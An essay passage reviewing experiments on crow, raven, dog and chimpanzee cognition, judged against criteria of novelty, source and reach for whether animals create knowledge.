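In 2002 the Oxford zoologists Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik described a captive New Caledonian crow named Betty. She and her mate had to lift a small bucket of food out of a vertical tube, using either a hooked wire or a straight one. When her mate flew off with the hook, Betty bent the straight wire into a new hook and pulled up the bucket. The researchers then gave her only straight wire, and she bent it and got the food in nine of ten valid trials. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, a later study of cockatoos, notes that children fail this task up to the age of five and most succeed only at eight.

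When Betty bent garden wire, nobody had seen a wild crow bend anything, so she seemed to have invented the method. Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016) later reported in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* that 18 recently caught wild crows in field aviaries made 85 hooked sticks from plant stems, and that ten of the birds deliberately bent the shafts. Most held the stick underfoot and pulled with the bill. One wedged it upright in a hole and pulled it sideways, as Betty had done. Betty had grown up in the wild before her capture, so she may not have invented the method.

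Deutsch could only suppose an ancestral need behind the cat's jump, but field biologists found the behaviour that such an explanation requires in Betty's case. Rutz and colleagues do not claim that this rules out understanding. They point out that the original experiment lacked a control task in which straight wire would have worked. If Betty had bent the wire in that task too, her bending would look like a routine. In a follow-up, she learned over several trials to bend straight aluminium strips and to straighten U-shaped ones, which counts somewhat against a fixed routine.

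However, finding a behaviour in the wild doesn't show that it is genetic. Bluff, Weir and colleagues (2007) reported that young crows develop tool use without an older bird to learn from. But *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, a review from December 2025, describes skilled stick users that had never made pandanus tools and didn't start when given the leaves. Wild crows could inherit the habit of bending stems, learn it from their parents, or discover it for themselves. Betty's hook therefore passes the test of novelty only in its application to wire, and its source and reach are still undecided. Rutz and colleagues think there is a better case for spontaneous hook making in captive rooks, which do not use foraging tools in the wild, though they may bend twigs when they build nests.

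### Tools made from parts

*Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* (von Bayern, Danel and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that gave eight wild-caught crows a problem with no known counterpart in the wild. The crows first learned to push a long dowel through a slot in a transparent box and slide food along a track until it fell out. The researchers then replaced the dowels with hollow syringe barrels and thinner rods, all about 8 cm long. The food lay 15 cm behind the slot, so no single piece could reach it, but a rod pushed firmly into a barrel made a tool that was long enough.

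Four of the eight crows joined pieces into a tool long enough to reach the food, and got it, after handling the pieces for four to six minutes. One succeeded on its first attempt at joining two pieces, and the others failed three, seven and ten times first. The remaining four kept poking at the food with pieces that were too short. By comparison, when Wolfgang Köhler watched the chimpanzee Sultan join two bamboo poles a century ago, Sultan had already handled them for over an hour and had seen a person poke a finger into the hollow end.

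The first join might have been an accident. These crows tend to probe holes with sticks, and modelling clay in each barrel gripped the rod. A bird searching a barrel for food could have joined the pieces by chance and then noticed that the longer tool was useful. Von Bayern and colleagues doubt this, because probing crows make quick up-and-down movements, whereas these birds pressed the pieces together steadily and carried the joined tool straight to the box.

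The researchers also tested whether the birds built tools only when they needed them. In half of the trials the food was only 6 cm away, so a single piece was enough. The four crows began with a joined tool in 79 per cent of trials with distant food and 29 per cent of trials with near food. All four did so more often when the food was distant, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. When the researchers supplied pieces so short that reaching the food took three, one of the three birds tested, Mango, built three-piece tools and got the food in five of twelve trials. He also made some four-piece tools. The other two birds kept making two-piece tools that did not reach.

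This is the best corvid evidence for knowledge creation. The skill was new to the birds, no teacher had shown it to them, and no ancestor is known to have used it, so it passes the tests of novelty and source. It would pass even if the first join was an accident, as the first escapes of Thorndike's cats were. Whether it was an accident matters more for the test of reach. All four birds repeated the skill with drinking straws, but that required the same movement on similar objects. Building longer tools for more distant food suggests some grasp of what the length is for, but there were too few birds to decide whether the skill has reach.

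### A size held in memory

Before the wire-bending trials, Betty had used a ready-made hook a few times, so she may have been reproducing a shape she remembered. Jelbert, Hosking and colleagues (2018), in *Mental template matching is a potential cultural transmission mechanism*, tested whether crows can reproduce objects from memory. Eight New Caledonian crows learned to drop pieces of card into a vending machine for food. By choosing between ready-made pieces, they then learned that only one size earned food, either 40 × 60 mm or 15 × 25 mm. The researchers then replaced those pieces with large sheets, from which the crows had to tear their own. Once a bird had made 20 pieces, the researchers reversed the rule and repeated the test.

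*Hooded crows (Corvus cornix) manufacture objects relative to a mental template* (Smirnova, Bulgakova and colleagues, 2024) reports that a species not known for making tools in the wild can make objects guided by a remembered model. The crows tore off pieces and dropped them into a machine that had earlier rewarded them for either large or small pieces. The machine now rewarded half of the pieces at random, whatever their size, so the birds could not learn the right size from these rewards. Even so, the average piece was 2.47 times larger in area when the large size had been rewarded earlier. Six of the eight birds showed a clear difference, and the two that did not were juveniles. The large model had 6.4 times the area of the small one, so most birds remembered "larger" or "smaller" better than they reproduced the size itself. The exception was a female called Emma. Of her 40 pieces, 39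 were closer to the rewarded size than to the other, and she sometimes trimmed a piece that was too long before dropping it in.

The crows had to discover which size was rewarded, and this discovery passes the tests of novelty and source, as the habits of Thorndike's cats do. But the researchers had supplied the design that the birds reproduced. The experiment does not test reach, because the choice of rewarded size was arbitrary and gave the crows nothing to explain. It does show that crows can make an object from memory without a model or a useful reward present, which may affect how tool designs pass between birds.

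### Raising water with stones

In one of Aesop's fables, a thirsty crow drops pebbles into a pitcher until the water rises high enough to drink. In the laboratory version, meat floats on a cork in a tube, just out of reach. Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*, gave up to six New Caledonian crows six choices between tubes or objects, with 20 trials for each. Logan, Jelbert and colleagues (2014), in *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*, repeated the tasks with other birds, modifying several of the tasks. Both teams first trained the crows to drop stones down a dry tube onto a collapsing platform, so the birds did not come up with stone dropping on their own.

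| Choice (better option first) | Correct choices, Jelbert and colleagues | Birds that passed, Logan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Water or sand | 76% (6 birds) | 3 of 5 |
| Sinking or floating objects | 88% (6 birds) | 6 of 6 |
| Solid or hollow objects | 89% (5 birds) | 6 of 6 |
| Narrow or wide tube, equal water levels | 56% of first drops, near chance (5 birds) | 4 of 6 |
| Wide tube with high water or narrow tube with low water | 87% (4 birds) | 3 of 4 |
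| U-tube, connection hidden | 49% (4 birds) | 1 of 5 |
| U-tube, connection visible | Not tried | 0 of 5 |

The narrow tube is better when the water levels are equal, because each object raises the water further. In the first study, the crows had twelve objects, enough to reach the meat in either tube, and they showed no preference. Logan's team gave crows four objects, enough only for the narrow tube. Four of six birds learned to choose it, and three of those four switched to the wide tube when its water started much higher.

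Each useful stone also brings the meat visibly closer, which may work as a small reward. But reward alone doesn't explain all the results. In *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types* (2011), Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues found that crows learned to choose objects that raised the water but did not learn when the link between object and food was arbitrary. Eurasian jays likewise did worse when food moved towards them in steps for no physical reason. The birds could still be learning by association if they inherit a tendency to notice some links more easily than others, as rats connect sickness with a taste far more readily than with a light. Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind, and separately Laura Hennefield and colleagues, later analysed the combined data and concluded that the birds were learning by trial and error.

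The crows apparently like handling solid things, perhaps because these resemble stones, so their first choices are weak evidence against that conclusion, even though the birds made them before any feedback. In the first three tasks of the second study, the crows' first choice was right in 15 of 17 cases. But when Logan and colleagues offered solid and hollow objects of equal weight for use on the dry platform, where either kind worked, 95 per cent of the objects the crows dropped were solid. *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases* reports such biases in crows but not in children.

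The U-tube is closer to a test of reach. The meat floats in a tube too thin for stones. A pipe underneath connects this tube to a wider one, so a stone dropped into the wide tube raises the meat. A second wide tube is not connected. With the pipe hidden, one of Logan's crows, Kitty, learned to follow a coloured marker on the correct tube. When the researchers removed the markers and exposed the pipe, Kitty and the other four birds chose at random.

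Choosing by tube width passes the tests of novelty and source for the three birds that switched. The crows failed the test of reach, but they rarely bent down to look at the pipe and may never have noticed it. Children of seven or eight pass the version with the pipe hidden, but most do it as Kitty did, by learning which tube works. Nobody had yet given them the version with the pipe visible.

### The block that crows did not pick up

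All these birds learned from the results of their own actions. A person can also watch one thing cause another and then bring about the same effect by a new action. *Of babies and birds* (Taylor, Cheke and colleagues, 2014) tested whether New Caledonian crows and two-year-old children can do this. A clear box held a small platform with food on it, and a block dropped through the correct hole would tip the platform and release the food. In half of the trials, a block with meat wired to it sat on a ledge inside the box. When a crow pulled at the meat, it knocked the block onto the platform, and more meat fell out. In the other half, the block lay on the ground in front of the box, and the crow had to pick it up and drop it through the hole.

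None of the five crows did so in 100 such trials each. Sixteen of 22 children succeeded, with at most ten such trials each and a marble as the reward. Three other crows learned the whole action when the researchers moved the block in stages from the ledge to the ground and rewarded each stage, so crows are able to make the movement.

In the first 20 or so trials, three of the five crows picked up the block and dropped it, but by the end none of them touched it. The procedure may have encouraged them to give up. Pushing the block off the ledge earned a reward every time, so a crow that found the block on the ground could wait for the next trial. An adult urged the children to get the ball, and the children probably had long experience of putting toys through holes.

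Jacobs and colleagues (2015) replied in *Corvids create novel causal interventions after all* that flaws in method and theory made the negative conclusion premature, and that the treatment of earlier work was ambiguous. Taylor's group answered that there was still no conclusive evidence that corvids had the ability. Much of the disagreement concerns a 2009 experiment in which crows that had pushed a platform down with their beaks later dropped stones on it when it was out of reach. Taylor and colleagues do not count this as evidence because those crows had felt the platform move instead of only watching it.

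That distinction matters for whether crows can learn causes by observation alone, but it matters less for knowledge creation, because a crow that uses a stone instead of its beak has found something new however it learned about the platform. The 2009 result passes the novelty test and probably the source test. The five crows in the 2014 experiment never acquired the knowledge being studied, so they pass none of the three tests. The three trained birds pass only the novelty test, because their trainers led them to the solution step by step.

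### Causes that nobody can see

Crows that drop stones on a platform may understand that an object must hit it hard enough, or only that an object must touch it. Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues (2016), in *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?*, offered crows heavy and light objects in different colours, of which only the heavy ones would tip the platform. None of the crows that solved the task preferred the heavy objects. In the 2009 experiment, some birds had tried to drop a feather.

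Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli would expect this pattern. In "Darwin's Mistake" (2008), they argued that animals learn about relations they can perceive, such as contact, and can generalise them to new cases, but only humans reinterpret those relations in terms of things nobody can perceive, such as force, gravity or another creature's beliefs. If they are right, no animal passes the test of reach in Deutsch's sense, because his best examples of explanation, such as the tilt of the Earth's axis, account for what people see by something they do not see.

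*Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) reviews tests of this idea in New Caledonian crows. In one set of experiments, six birds had to pull meat out of a horizontal tube without letting it drop into a hole. Three learned to do it. They still succeeded after the researchers removed irrelevant features such as the hole's blue rim, and they also succeeded at a task that looked quite different, using a table with a hole in it. Apes often fail to transfer the skill to the table. But the crows failed with a tube that had two holes, only one of which had a base and could trap the meat. They had apparently learned to keep food away from holes without connecting this to the fact that things fall.

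Taylor concludes that there is no evidence that these crows reason about unobservable causes, but that it is too early to say they cannot. One reason is that the tests go straight from visible causes to causes that can never be seen, and omit causes that are merely hidden. In one experiment, crows seemed to infer that a person they had watched enter a hide was moving a stick that poked out of it, though critics have proposed associative explanations. Taylor suggests testing crows on hidden objects, hidden causes and unobservable causes in turn, with similar equipment throughout. The other reason is that success depends heavily on the task. The species that ignored weight when dropping objects could, in a later study, judge it by watching how objects moved in a breeze.

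A defender of Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli could say that swaying is visible, and that a crow need only link it with objects that felt light. But an unobservable cause can affect an animal only through observable signs, so this objection can always be raised, and it would apply equally to a child too young to talk. It becomes less convincing as the signs in training and testing grow less alike. The signs differed between the tube and the table, and three crows still managed the transfer. That result meets the criteria of novelty and source and partly meets that of reach, but the second hole shows how limited the birds' understanding was. The comparison with people also needs care, since Jelbert and colleagues note that adult humans make some of the same mistakes as animals on an upside-down version of the tube.

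Recent studies of geometry and number in crows concern relations the birds can perceive. In 2025 Philipp Schmidbauer, Madita Hahn and Andreas Nieder reported that two carrion crows could pick the odd shape out of six on a screen. After training on obviously different shapes, the crows could also spot a slightly distorted four-sided figure, and they did better when the other five were regular, like squares. In 2024 Diana Liao and colleagues reported training three carrion crows to caw between one and four times in response to different signals. The crows in the first study seem to have already had an eye for regularity rather than creating it during the experiment, and the trainers in the second supplied the rule about cawing. Neither study tests whether crows can explain anything, and neither conflicts with Penn and his colleagues' argument.

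### Whether ravens plan

An animal that could plan would be a Popperian creature in Godfrey-Smith's full sense, and it would not have to wait for a lucky accident. Using several tools in a row is not enough to show planning. In *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* (2009), Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues had seven birds use up to three tools in sequence to reach food, and they point out that quite different mental processes could produce the same behaviour.

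In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath, of Lund University, reported a more direct test with five hand-raised ravens. Ravens do not use tools in the wild. The birds learned to open a box by dropping a stone into it, and to trade a bottle cap with a person for food. They also spent a few minutes with other objects that never brought a reward. Then, with no box or trading partner available, each raven chose between the useful object and three useless ones. It could use the chosen object 15 minutes later or, in another experiment, 17 hours later. In further trials the choice included a small treat the raven could eat at once.

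Guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time, or 20 per cent when the treat was among the options. The ravens did far better and usually passed up the treat. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan flexibly for the future, much as apes do.

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, put simulated ravens through the same training and tests. His model resembles the reward learning described for the cat and the counter, with two quantities that change after each step:

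Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here v is the value of doing something with an object, such as picking up the bottle cap, and w is the value of the object itself. u′ is the inborn value of whatever comes next, and w′ is its learned value. The learning rate, α, was 0.2. Lind set the value of the good food at 6 and the small treat at 2. Value spreads back from the food to the waiting person and then to picking up the cap, as it did along the cat's route to the door.

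The ravens had at least 35 practice trades. If a simulated raven completes the sequence that often, and we ignore a small penalty that Lind applied to each action, the value of picking up the cap reaches almost 6. The value of taking the treat is 2. In Lind's model, the odds of choosing one action over another are e raised to the difference between their values. The odds in favour of the cap are therefore about e⁴, or 55 to 1, so the simulated raven nearly always turns down the treat, without considering the future.

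Across 500 simulated birds, the model reproduced the main pattern of the results, including weaker performance when the treat was on offer and nearly perfect performance when the birds could use the object at once. The simulated birds did worse than the real ravens with the stone, and Lind suggests this may be because the real ones had long experience of people and objects. When he removed w, so that objects could not gain value of their own, the simulated birds failed and took the treat.

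The simulation shows that associative learning could have produced these results, and Lind claims only that nobody can rule it out. Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond what the animal can currently sense, in areas for which it has no predisposition. Lind's model satisfies that definition, although it cannot imagine anything. On the three tests, using stones and caps was new to the ravens, but the experimenters had taught them to do it. Whether the birds added anything themselves by choosing ahead of time depends on which account is right, so both source and reach are undecided.

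A better experiment would withhold rewards during the test, as Lind recommends, so that the birds could not learn from their choices, and it would make the objects equally valuable. Suppose a raven has opened one box with a stone and another with a stick, equally often and for the same food. An experimenter shows it the first box, takes the box away and offers both tools. A raven that relies only on a stored value for each tool should choose either one equally often, whereas a raven that considers what it will need should take the stone. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) came close to this design. The crows saw a baited apparatus, chose among five objects five minutes later and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. They chose the tool that fitted, but they had learned this order of events in training, so the sight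 of an apparatus could have become a signal to pick a particular tool.

Changing the circumstances after training would avoid that problem. The experimenter could let the raven discover, while it has no stone, that the box has jammed and no longer gives food. In Lind's model, this lowers the value of the box, but the value of picking up a stone does not change until the bird next carries one to the box. The simulated raven would therefore take the stone on the next trial. If a real raven left the stone behind the first time it had the choice, it would have combined two things it had learned separately and reached a conclusion that neither its training nor its rewards had given it.

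## Categories, detours and changes of belief in dogs and chimpanzees

Deutsch told Patel that a dog caught in a bush can't make its situation temporarily worse in order to get out. This claim is easier to test than his other remarks, and psychologists have been giving dogs a similar problem for more than a century.

### Walking away from food

In a detour experiment, an animal can see what it wants through a fence or a window but has to move away from it to reach it. Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017), in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, counted at least 127 such studies on at least 96 species. One of the earliest was by L. T. Hobhouse, whose dogs could see their owner through a window but had to go round by the door. Wolfgang Köhler put food behind wire fences. His dogs and chimpanzees usually went round, while his chickens often tried to go straight through the wire.

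Dogs can move away from a goal in order to reach it, so Deutsch's remark is wrong if he meant it to cover fences. But *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers* recounts that when Köhler put food directly behind the wire, a dog kept pushing at the fence, which he blamed on "the very nearness" of the food. The dog may not have known the way round, or it may have known but been unable to turn away from the food. The second explanation has some support, because dogs do better when they can't see through the barrier, even though the route is the same.

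Success also has more than one possible explanation. Köhler thought an animal had understood the problem if it ran to the food in one smooth curve, without first zigzagging in front of the fence. The psychologist Clark Hull offered a simpler account, in which each bump against the barrier weakens the animal's tendency to take the direct route until it takes the indirect one. A frustrated dog could also wander off, reach the end of the fence by accident and find the way clear. In one version of the task, 22 of 24 robots chose a correct route round a barrier, although their programs contained no map and no record of where the goal was. As Kabadayi and colleagues point out, this shows that a detour needn't involve a plan, but not how animals make detours.

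Dogs don't seem to understand barriers very well, judging by what they do after they have found a way round one. Péter Pongrácz and his colleagues in Budapest tested dogs with a V-shaped fence. *Breed differences in social cognition, inhibitory control, and spatial problem-solving ability* describes a recent version of the test, in which the dog starts about 40 cm outside the point of the V and has three minutes to reach food inside it. Pongrácz's dogs found it harder to get into the V than out of it. Once they had learned to go round, they tended to keep doing so even after the researchers opened a shortcut, especially if they had learned the route from a person.

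*The Effect of Domestication on Inhibitory Control* reports a similar problem with switching in the other direction. On their first attempt to get round a fence, wolves took 22 seconds on average and dogs took 34, and two dogs failed to do it within a minute. The researchers then opened doors in the fence. All the dogs went through them, while four wolves ignored the doors and went round again. When the researchers closed the doors, the wolves got round in about 10 seconds, but the dogs took 33, almost as long as at first.

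Deutsch's example fails, but his general theory survives, because the ancestors of dogs must often have chased prey around obstacles and could have passed on a program for doing so. The theory also suggests looking for a dog's limits in problems that have the same logic as a detour but that no wolf ever met.

In 2005 Britta Osthaus, Stephen Lea and Alan Slater put a treat behind a barrier and tied it to a string, with a wooden block on the end that a dog could reach. The dogs learned to pull out the treat when the string ran straight ahead. When it ran at an angle, they pawed at the spot nearest the treat, where there was nothing to pull. With two crossed strings, they tended to pull the wrong one. Dogs seem to solve string-pulling tasks by trial and error, and *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling* contrasts them with crows and parrots, which have often succeeded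 within seconds. The dogs that pawed at the barrier made much the same mistake as Köhler's dog at the wire, acting as close to the food as they could even though the solution was somewhere else.

### When the dog is its own obstacle

A dog stuck in a bush may also be keeping itself there by pulling. In *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle*, Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues (2021) tested whether dogs can notice that they are causing their own problem. Each dog stood on a small mat, and its owner asked it to pick up a toy and hand it over. The researchers had fastened the toy to the mat, so the dog couldn't lift it without stepping off. In the main control condition, they fastened the toy to the ground instead, so stepping off didn't help.

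On the first trial, 27 of 32 dogs left the mat when the toy was attached to it, compared with 14 of 32 when the toy was attached to the ground. Dogs whose toy was attached to the mat also left sooner, and more often with the toy still in their mouths, which suggests that they were still trying to deliver it rather than giving up. Discomfort at the mat moving under their paws probably doesn't explain the difference, because only 5 of 49 dogs stepped off when an experimenter tugged the mat with a rope.

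That is impressive for a first attempt, and human toddlers don't pass a similar test with a blanket until they are 18 months to two years old. But the test isn't quite equivalent to the bush problem, because stepping off a mat doesn't make anything worse, even briefly. The dog can keep hold of the toy the whole time. These were also adult pets trained to fetch, and some of them may have learned at home what happens when a dog pulls on a blanket it is standing on.

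A closer test would use a lead wound round a post, so that the dog could reach its food only by first walking back round the post. The experimenter would need to use young dogs that had never been tied up and compare them with dogs on a short straight lead, for which walking back would not help. If only the first group walked back on the first trial, Deutsch would have to say that a program for bushes also works for leads.

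### Dogs that know the names of their toys

Dogs can be tested on the names of objects as well as on detours around obstacles. Names test whether a dog can learn something that no wolf needed, since nothing in a wolf's past could have determined which toy people would call a frisbee. Most dogs learn commands such as "sit" but can't learn the names of objects. *Investigating responses to object-labels in the domestic dog (Canis familiaris)* notes that randomly chosen dogs failed to learn them even after months of intensive training.

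A few dogs can readily match an unfamiliar name to a new object. In 2004 Juliane Kaminski, Josep Call and Julia Fischer described Rico, a border collie that knew the names of about 200 objects. They put a new toy among seven familiar ones in another room. In each session the owner first asked for a familiar toy, and later for the new one by a name Rico had never heard. He brought the new toy in seven of ten sessions, when a random choice would have been right about once in eight. He did not bring it when first asked for a familiar toy, which suggests he wasn't simply choosing it because it was new. He seems to have reasoned, or behaved as if he had, that an unknown word must go with the toy that had no name yet.

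Another border collie, Chaser, learned more than 1,000 names over three years of intensive training. Dror, Miklósi and colleagues (2023), in *A citizen science model turns anecdotes into evidence*, spent five years searching for dogs like these and found 41, 23 of them border collies. Of the 35 owners who answered a questionnaire, 26 had not set out to teach the names and noticed only later that their dog had learned them during play.

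Tests of an animal's understanding of words have to rule out cueing, in which the animal reads a person's glance or posture instead of understanding the question. Dror's team put the toys in one room and the owner in another, and watched both over video. They told the owner which toy to ask for, in a random order. For a dog with 20 toys on the floor, they set the chance of a correct guess at 1 in 16, because the pile shrank to 16 before the owner refilled it. For dogs that knew fewer names, the chance was as high as 1 in 8. All 41 dogs did significantly better than chance, and on average they brought the right toy 75 per cent of the time.

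How their owners treat them doesn't seem to explain the difference between these dogs and ordinary ones. Sommese, Miklósi and colleagues (2026), in *Toy exploration in gifted word learner dogs and typical dogs*, asked the owners of border collies to play with two named toys for about two weeks. They then tested each dog with eight toys, which were out of the owner's sight. All ten dogs with a record of learning names did better than chance, which was 1 in 8, and none of the ordinary dogs did. But *Dogs as a model to study the emergence of concept manipulation skills* describes brain recordings which suggest that dogs may understand what object words refer to even when they don't show it by fetching. If so, some of the difference may be in how ordinary dogs use a word rather than in whether they have learned it.

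A name that a dog learns is new to the dog, but the dog doesn't create it. The owner supplies it, as an adult orca supplies its young with a hunting technique. Rico contributed a little himself, because nobody had shown him which toy the new word meant.

### Sorting by use and learning by overhearing

Claudia Fugazza, Dror and their colleagues have since asked whether these dogs can go beyond the names they are given. *Depths and limits of spontaneous categorization in a family dog* reports that an earlier dog, Whisky, brought new balls, ropes, rings and frisbees on request. Each time she chose from four unfamiliar objects, one of each type, so guessing would have been right one time in four. But balls look alike, so Whisky could have relied on shape alone.

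In 2025 Fugazza's group removed that possibility. Seven of the 11 dogs they recruited finished the study (six border collies and a blue heeler). Owners taught them two words, one for toys used in tug-of-war and one for toys the owner threw. The researchers assigned toys to the two groups at random, so the dogs couldn't tell the groups apart by looks. The owners then played with new toys in the same two ways without saying either word. Finally, each owner asked the dog for "a pull" or "a throw".

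On average, the dogs picked a correct new toy in 31 of 48 trials, according to Science News' *Tug or fetch?*. ELTE's *Dogs can extend word meanings to new objects based on function* (2025) describes this result as significantly above chance. The pile also held old toys, so a dog choosing at random would have been right less than half the time. Even with a 50% chance of being right on each trial, a dog would get 31 or more out of 48 only about 3% of the time.

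Fugazza takes this as evidence that the dogs understand what the toys are for. The result can also be explained more simply. If a dog has linked both the word "pull" and the new toy with tugging, the word will bring the toy to mind. The rats that drank orange and lime did something similar when they changed their liking for a flavour that wasn't in front of them. Either way, the dog has connected a word with a toy without being taught the connection. That passes the test of novelty and partly passes the test of source. It doesn't show reach in Deutsch's sense, because a dog can know that a toy is for tugging without knowing why some objects are good for tugging and others are not. The researchers assigned the toys at random, so there was no such reason for the dogs to find.

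A study published in Science in January 2026 tested how ten of the dogs learn words. In one condition, owners talked to the dog about two new toys, and in the other they discussed two new toys with someone else while the dog sat nearby. The dogs heard each name for a total of eight minutes. Vetmeduni's *How dogs learn by overhearing* reports that seven of the ten learned the names in both conditions. On the first test trials they were right 80 per cent of the time with names the owner had addressed to them and 100 per cent of the time with names they had overheard. A dog that simply went for the newest toys would have had to guess between at least two, so it would have been right no more than half the time.

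The researchers again kept the toys in a separate room, and Dror watched on camera as the dogs chose. In a harder version, the owner showed the dog a toy, dropped it into a bucket, and glanced at the bucket while saying the toy's name, but only once the dog could no longer see the toy. DeMarco reports in *Some Dogs Can Learn New Words Just by Eavesdropping* that five of eight dogs learned names this way. In Michigan Public's *These dogs can learn new words just by eavesdropping* (2026), the language scientist Rochelle Newman said that the overheard talk closely resembled how people usually speak to dogs, and that ordinary pets showed no such learning.

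These dogs are good at working out what people mean, which takes more than pairing a sound with whatever is in view. But none of the experiments requires a dog to discover that one of its beliefs was wrong, which a follower of Popper would consider the most important step.

### Chimpanzees and misleading evidence

In October 2025 Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and their colleagues reported in Science that chimpanzees change their minds in response to evidence. They ran five experiments at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda, each with 15 to 23 chimpanzees. In the basic task, an experimenter hid food in one of two boxes. The chimpanzee received a clue and chose a box, then received a clue pointing to the other box and could choose again. A strong clue was seeing the food, and a weak one was hearing something rattle when the experimenter shook the box.

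Varying the order of the clues helped distinguish between several explanations of the chimpanzees' choices. A chimpanzee that always followed the latest clue would switch every time, and one that stuck with its first choice would never switch, whatever the order. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a summary of a talk on this research, reports that the 15 animals were more likely to switch when the weak clue came first. The difference was statistically significant in both of the first two experiments (p < .001 in each).

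A chimpanzee could still manage this with a simple rule, such as "go where you saw food and forget everything else". In the third experiment, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*, the researchers added an empty box and then took away the box with the strong clue. Most of the chimpanzees chose the box with the weak clue over the empty one, so they had not forgotten the weak clue when a better one appeared.

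The fourth experiment tested whether each clue just makes a box a bit more attractive, so that the chimpanzee goes to the box with the highest total. The experimenter either shook the same box again, which told the chimpanzee nothing new, or dropped a second piece of food into it. The chimpanzees were much more likely to change their choice after seeing the food drop. This counts against the idea that they simply add up clues, although the sight of falling food could also be more exciting than a second rattle.

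The fifth experiment is the important one for the debate about criticism. Philosophers distinguish two ways evidence can count against a belief. *Nonverbal Rationality?*, a study of toddlers, dogs and pigs by Blakey and colleagues, illustrates the more direct way with someone who believes there are apples in the cupboard, then opens it and sees none. Replacing the belief takes no reflection, because the evidence contradicts it outright. Evidence can also undermine a belief by removing the reason for holding it, without showing that it is false. If a friend told you about the apples and you learn that he meant a different cupboard, there may still be apples in yours, but you no longer have any reason to think so.

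Schleihauf's team tested this second kind with 22 chimpanzees. In the sound version, a chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled. The experimenter then took out either a stone or a leaf, and only the stone could have made the noise. In the picture version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or a clear screen.

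The chimpanzees switched to the other box significantly more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen, and the effect was about equally strong for sight and sound. The leaf was a useful control because it was as inedible as the stone, so a chimpanzee that merely avoided boxes containing rubbish would have avoided both. Surprise doesn't explain the difference either, because the experimenter revealed something in every case.

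"No one really believed that they would do it," Engelmann told 404 Media. He says the animal is thinking about its own evidence. It believed there was food because of the noise, and now that it has seen the stone, it must give up that belief. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the study, agreed in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that the animals have some complex awareness. He is agnostic about what that awareness contains, since they may think mainly in pictures.

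The switch could still have an associative explanation. A chimpanzee could weaken its association between the rattle and food once a stone turns up that explains the sound, much as the rats revised their liking for orange after tasting lime alone. The original Rescorla–Wagner formula can't do this, but a revised formula could, which would explain the switch without any thought about evidence. Such a mechanism would also let one cause compete with another, which isn't so far from what Engelmann describes.

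No comparable result exists for dogs. In the study by Blakey and colleagues, toddlers, dogs and pigs watched one person who always indicated the right screen and another who was right only half the time. When the two people later used a new gesture, neither the children nor the animals were warier of the unreliable person. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* reports that human adults do discriminate in such cases, depending on how strong the evidence against a person is. But this task was harder than the chimpanzees', because the subjects had to work out over many trials that someone was unreliable, whereas the chimpanzees saw a stone pulled out of a box, which made the unreliability obvious. Two-year-old children also failed, so the dogs' failure is weak evidence that dogs lack an ability people have.

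### Looking before choosing

Criticism also involves looking for errors before they cause trouble, which requires some sense that one might be wrong. Great apes look for information when they need it. Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence* notes that chimpanzees follow trails of crumbs to food and look for more evidence when what they have is unclear. In 2001 Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter hid food in one of several tubes while chimpanzees and orangutans either watched or could not see. When the apes hadn't seen where the food went, they were more likely to bend down and look through the tubes before choosing.

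Dogs do something similar. In 2018 Julia Belger and Juliane Bräuer hid a reward behind one of two V-shaped fences, each with a small gap at its point. Dogs looked through a gap more often when they had not seen where the reward was hidden.

The usual objection is that an animal can do this without knowing that it is ignorant. It may only be following the rule "look around until you see food", which a hungry animal would probably inherit. Under that rule, an ape that has watched the food go into a tube has already seen it and can stop looking.

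Looking through a tube differs from criticising a belief in a more important way. An ape that hasn't seen the food being hidden has no belief about where it is, so it looks to find out. In Schleihauf's fifth experiment the chimpanzees did have a belief, but the experimenter found the fault in it and showed it to them. Neither experiment shows an animal looking for a fault in something it already believes.

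### Whether this is criticism of an explanation

The case for saying yes is stronger than critical rationalists might expect. The anthropologist Brian Hare called his commentary on the study *Chimpanzees are natural scientists* (2025). A chimpanzee that hears a rattle and expects food has, in effect, a small theory that explains the noise by something it can't see. The stone is a rival explanation for the same noise, and the chimpanzee drops its first theory before it has opened the box and been disappointed. Popper wrote that a believer without language perishes along with a false belief, but the chimpanzee gave up its false belief and got another chance at the apple.

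One argument that the chimpanzee did not create knowledge is that it contributed very little, since it only switched from one of two boxes to the other. Its belief was about where the food was, and it may have switched without any idea of why the box rattled. Popper also thought that criticism needs theories that people can put into words and examine together. Schleihauf herself told Scientific American that "we give and ask for reasons", and she thinks this exchange may be what makes human rationality special. Deutsch could add that chimpanzees have always had to judge where food is, so natural selection may have supplied the whole procedure for weighing sights against sounds.

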